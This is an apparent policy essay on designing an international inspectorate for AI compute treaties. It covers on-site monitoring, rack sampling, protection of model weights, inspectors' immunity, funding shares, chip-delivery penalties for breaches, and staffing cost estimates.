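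Inspectors who visited quarterly could miss a two-month training run, so they would have to leave cameras, seals and power meters on site. This technology is familiar, and the IAEA already operates more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, because states hesitate to accuse one another. That would work well at declared sites, where a meter could show an unexplained rise in power use, and the 24-hour rule allows for it. Undeclared sites have no meters, so inspectors would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as satellite images, and an automatic rule could send them into a military base because of a new cooling plant.

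### Racks, logs and model weights

> Inspectors shall choose which racks to examine. They may read serial numbers, check seals and cables, and see when each job started, how long it ran, and how many chips and how much power it used. The host may cover anything else if it offers another way to answer the inspectors' question.

Inspectors do not have to open every rack. If a fraction f of the racks in a large data centre differ from the declaration and inspectors pick n at random, their chance of finding at least one is

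1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the racks are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are wrong, inspectors need to sample about 300 racks for the same chance. A team of six could check 300 racks in five days if each person examined ten a day.

Random checks would reveal missing chips and broken seals, but little about what the chips have been computing. The job records help, though an operator could falsify them, so inspectors would compare them with power meter readings. The draft treaty goes much further and lets the technical body examine all the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP. That would make cheating harder, but companies would have to show foreign inspectors nearly everything that distinguishes their models from a rival's.

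> Model weights, training data and customers' data shall stay in the building. Inspectors who need to test them shall use a computer that both sides have examined and sealed, and shall take away only the result. The body shall share its findings with all members but shall not share raw records with any member.

Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A model with 700 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 700 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The draft treaty forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data. But it lets the technical body obtain copies of a model during and after training, and a central store of those copies would be a prime target for spies.

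The rule on sharing departs most clearly from the draft treaty. Washington and Beijing would probably prefer raw records so they could draw their own conclusions. The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex takes a middle course by giving members general reports and declarations under secrecy rules. An AI inspectorate should begin by sharing less than the OPCW does, because states can allow more sharing later but cannot take back what a rival has learned.

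### Who the inspectors are

A member has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector. If it does not respond in that time, the inspector is accepted. The member may later remove an inspector only if there is credible evidence of misconduct or it has already accepted a replacement with similar skills. Inspectors, including staff on loan, shall have the same immunities as OPCW inspectors. The head of the body shall waive an inspector's immunity if there is credible evidence that the inspector has stolen data.

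Iran showed how much damage a state can do by removing a few specialists, and AI specialists would be even harder to replace. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The body would be tempted to borrow engineers from companies and governments, as UNSCOM did. Staff on loan should take pay and instructions only from the body, and should not inspect their usual employer or its competitors. The second rule would keep an engineer from Google out of most large American data centres, so borrowed engineers would be more useful at headquarters, designing tests and checking equipment. Hiring only permanent staff would protect independence better, but it would cost more and might leave the body short of recent experience.

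Immunity would create a problem at data centres that chemical inspectors hardly face. The host may not search an OPCW inspector's papers, but a data centre's operator will want to be sure that nobody leaves with a drive. Inspectors could use equipment that stays at the site, write their notes on paper and walk through a scanner that detects electronics, so the host could check for devices without reading anything. If the scanner detected a device, both sides would seal it for a third party to examine, and the inspector would remain free to leave.

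### Paying for the body

> Members shall pay fixed shares of the budget, none above 25%, six months in advance. The body shall keep a reserve equal to half a year's spending. Members may give extra money for equipment and training, but not for inspections of a named country. No member may reduce its dues because another has broken these terms.

Requiring members to pay in advance addresses the late dues that have disrupted the OPCW, and the limit on earmarking stops a rich member from buying extra inspections of its rival. Capping each member's share at 25% means at least four members must pay, so neither the United States nor China could halve the budget by withholding its share.

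A levy on chips would be the main alternative. If companies sold a million covered chips a year (a hypothetical figure), a $24 charge on each would raise $24 million. No parliament would have to vote on the money every year. But a few governments would collect most of it and could stop doing so, and the inspectorate would have a financial interest in rising chip sales.

### Breach and restoration

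> A member has five days to explain a missing declaration or a refused visit. If inspectors report that the breach continues ten days later, exporting members shall stop sending chips to the site's owner. After another 30 days, they shall stop sending chips to the whole country. A three-quarters majority of the council may suspend either step.

Penalizing the owner first gives a company reason to press its government, which seems to have worked when the United States threatened Chinese companies over unfinished checks. The penalty takes effect unless the council stops it, so no single member can block it to protect an ally. The inspectors decide only whether the breach has ended, which they can judge from what they saw.

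The draft treaty would also let members sabotage, seize or bomb equipment as a last resort. Scher and colleagues consider this threat essential because they believe one secret project could kill everyone. If they are right, a halt in chip deliveries would be far too weak. But inspectors lost access after the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, so an attack would probably end the monitoring that the treaty depends on. Scher and colleagues also count it as an advantage that chips gathered into declared sites would be easier to disable. A government that feared attack would see that as a reason not to declare its sites.

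Another option is a switch that lets outsiders turn chips off remotely. Using it could harm those who have no say in the dispute, such as a hospital that relies on the chips. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both monitor and punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Stopping chip deliveries would do little to the United States. China could threaten to close its own data centres to inspectors if the United States refused inspections, but carrying out the threat would leave both countries uninspected.

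> Deliveries shall resume within ten days of a report that the member has ended the breach. No other dispute may delay them. If records are missing, the member shall first accept a full count of its chips.

Iraq never learned exactly what would end its sanctions, and in July 2026 Iran lost its oil licence over attacks on ships. A state that expects the same treatment has little reason to correct a breach. Requiring a full count of a state's chips prevents it from shutting inspectors out for a month, moving the chips and then returning to good standing. If the council instead decided when to resume supply, it could take the seriousness of the breach into account, but any member with enough influence could add new demands.

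### How many inspectors it would take

A simple calculation shows the scale of the work. Every input below is an assumption:

- 100 declared sites
- four visits a year to each
- six inspectors on each visit, for five days
- 200 days of inspection a year from each inspector
- $400,000 a year for each inspector, including travel, equipment and a share of the headquarters

The year's 400 visits take 100 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 12,000 inspector-days. If each inspector works 200 days a year, the body needs 60 inspectors, who cost $24 million. If a member that pays 25% of that cost withholds half its dues, the body loses $3 million, which would have paid for 7.5 inspectors, enough for 50 visits.

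The next table changes one assumption at a time. In every case one member withholds half its dues.

| Change | Inspectors needed | Annual cost | Inspectors lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | $24 million | 7.5 |
| Two visits a year | 30 | $12 million | 3.75 |
| 300 sites | 180 | $72 million | 22.5 |
| 120 days of inspection a year | 100 | $40 million | 12.5 |
| $1 million per inspector | 60 | $60 million | 7.5 |
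| Member pays 50% of the budget | 60 | $24 million | 15 |
| Two resident inspectors per site | 200 | $80 million | 25 |
| Two inspectors on duty at all hours | 1,095 | $438 million | 137 |

If a member withholds its payment, the number of inspectors the body loses depends on that member's share of the budget. The cost of each inspector does not affect the number lost, because the budget rises in proportion. With a reserve of $12 million, the body could cover a $3 million shortfall for four years, but a member that paid half the budget could exhaust the reserve in two years by withholding its payments.

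The figure of 200 days is probably too high, because it leaves hardly any time for travel, training and reports. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors and planned 210 inspections of chemical plants in 2026, alongside its other work. A body with 60 inspectors would struggle to make 400 six-person visits, so 100 inspectors and $40 million is a safer estimate.

Keeping inspectors on site permanently would cost much more. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and copying that would cost $80 million. The last row, which assumes eight-hour shifts, may still be too low, because about 30 American inspectors lived beside a single Soviet missile factory to watch its gate, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The continuous monitoring in the draft treaty would be affordable only if cameras and sensors did most of it.

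Money is still unlikely to be the main obstacle. At 2025 prices, the chips in the smallest site members would have to declare cost about $31 million, more than the whole inspectorate would spend in a year under the original assumptions.

### Trade and military secrets

Companies and armed forces could object that inspectors would learn how a developer trains its models, which customers rent its chips and where a country's most important computers are. Such objections can stop an agreement. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets.

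The simplest technical way to protect confidential information is to collect less of it. Counting chips, checking seals and reading a power meter reveal nothing about a model's weights. These methods are well established in other kinds of inspection, and the largest data centres are already publicly known. But a competitor could use detailed power records to work out when a company began training its next model, so the inspectorate would have to protect those records.

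The sealed computer is a much less certain answer. It would have to check what a data centre had been running and reveal only whether the work matched the declaration. That is harder than the task of the information barriers designed for warheads, which only had to measure physical properties. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still need a way to show from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and tests that can recognise code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. Researchers also need tamper-proof enclosures and small computer clusters that rival states can secure together.

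No one has shown that the United States and China would trust the same device, either. Better chips might eventually make this possible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing strong enough security features would take two to five years, and they had seen little progress by late 2025.

The legal safeguards against theft by inspectors are secrecy agreements, a duty to waive a thief's immunity, and compensation for the owner. They give inspectors clear rules and a reason to fear breaking them. They offer little protection against a government that plants a spy on the team, because it can bring the spy home before anyone discovers the theft. Compensation also may not cover the loss, since a leading model could be worth far more than the inspectorate's entire budget. It is unproven whether legal penalties would deter such a theft, because the OPCW has never held anything so valuable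 and easy to copy.

Military data centres are the hardest case. The draft treaty allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. A state could then carry out a forbidden training run in a military building, where inspectors would depend on the least proven technology. Until the sealed devices work, members could declare the size of these sites and let inspectors measure, from outside, the power entering them. That would limit how much computing a state could hide there, but it would not show what the computers were doing.
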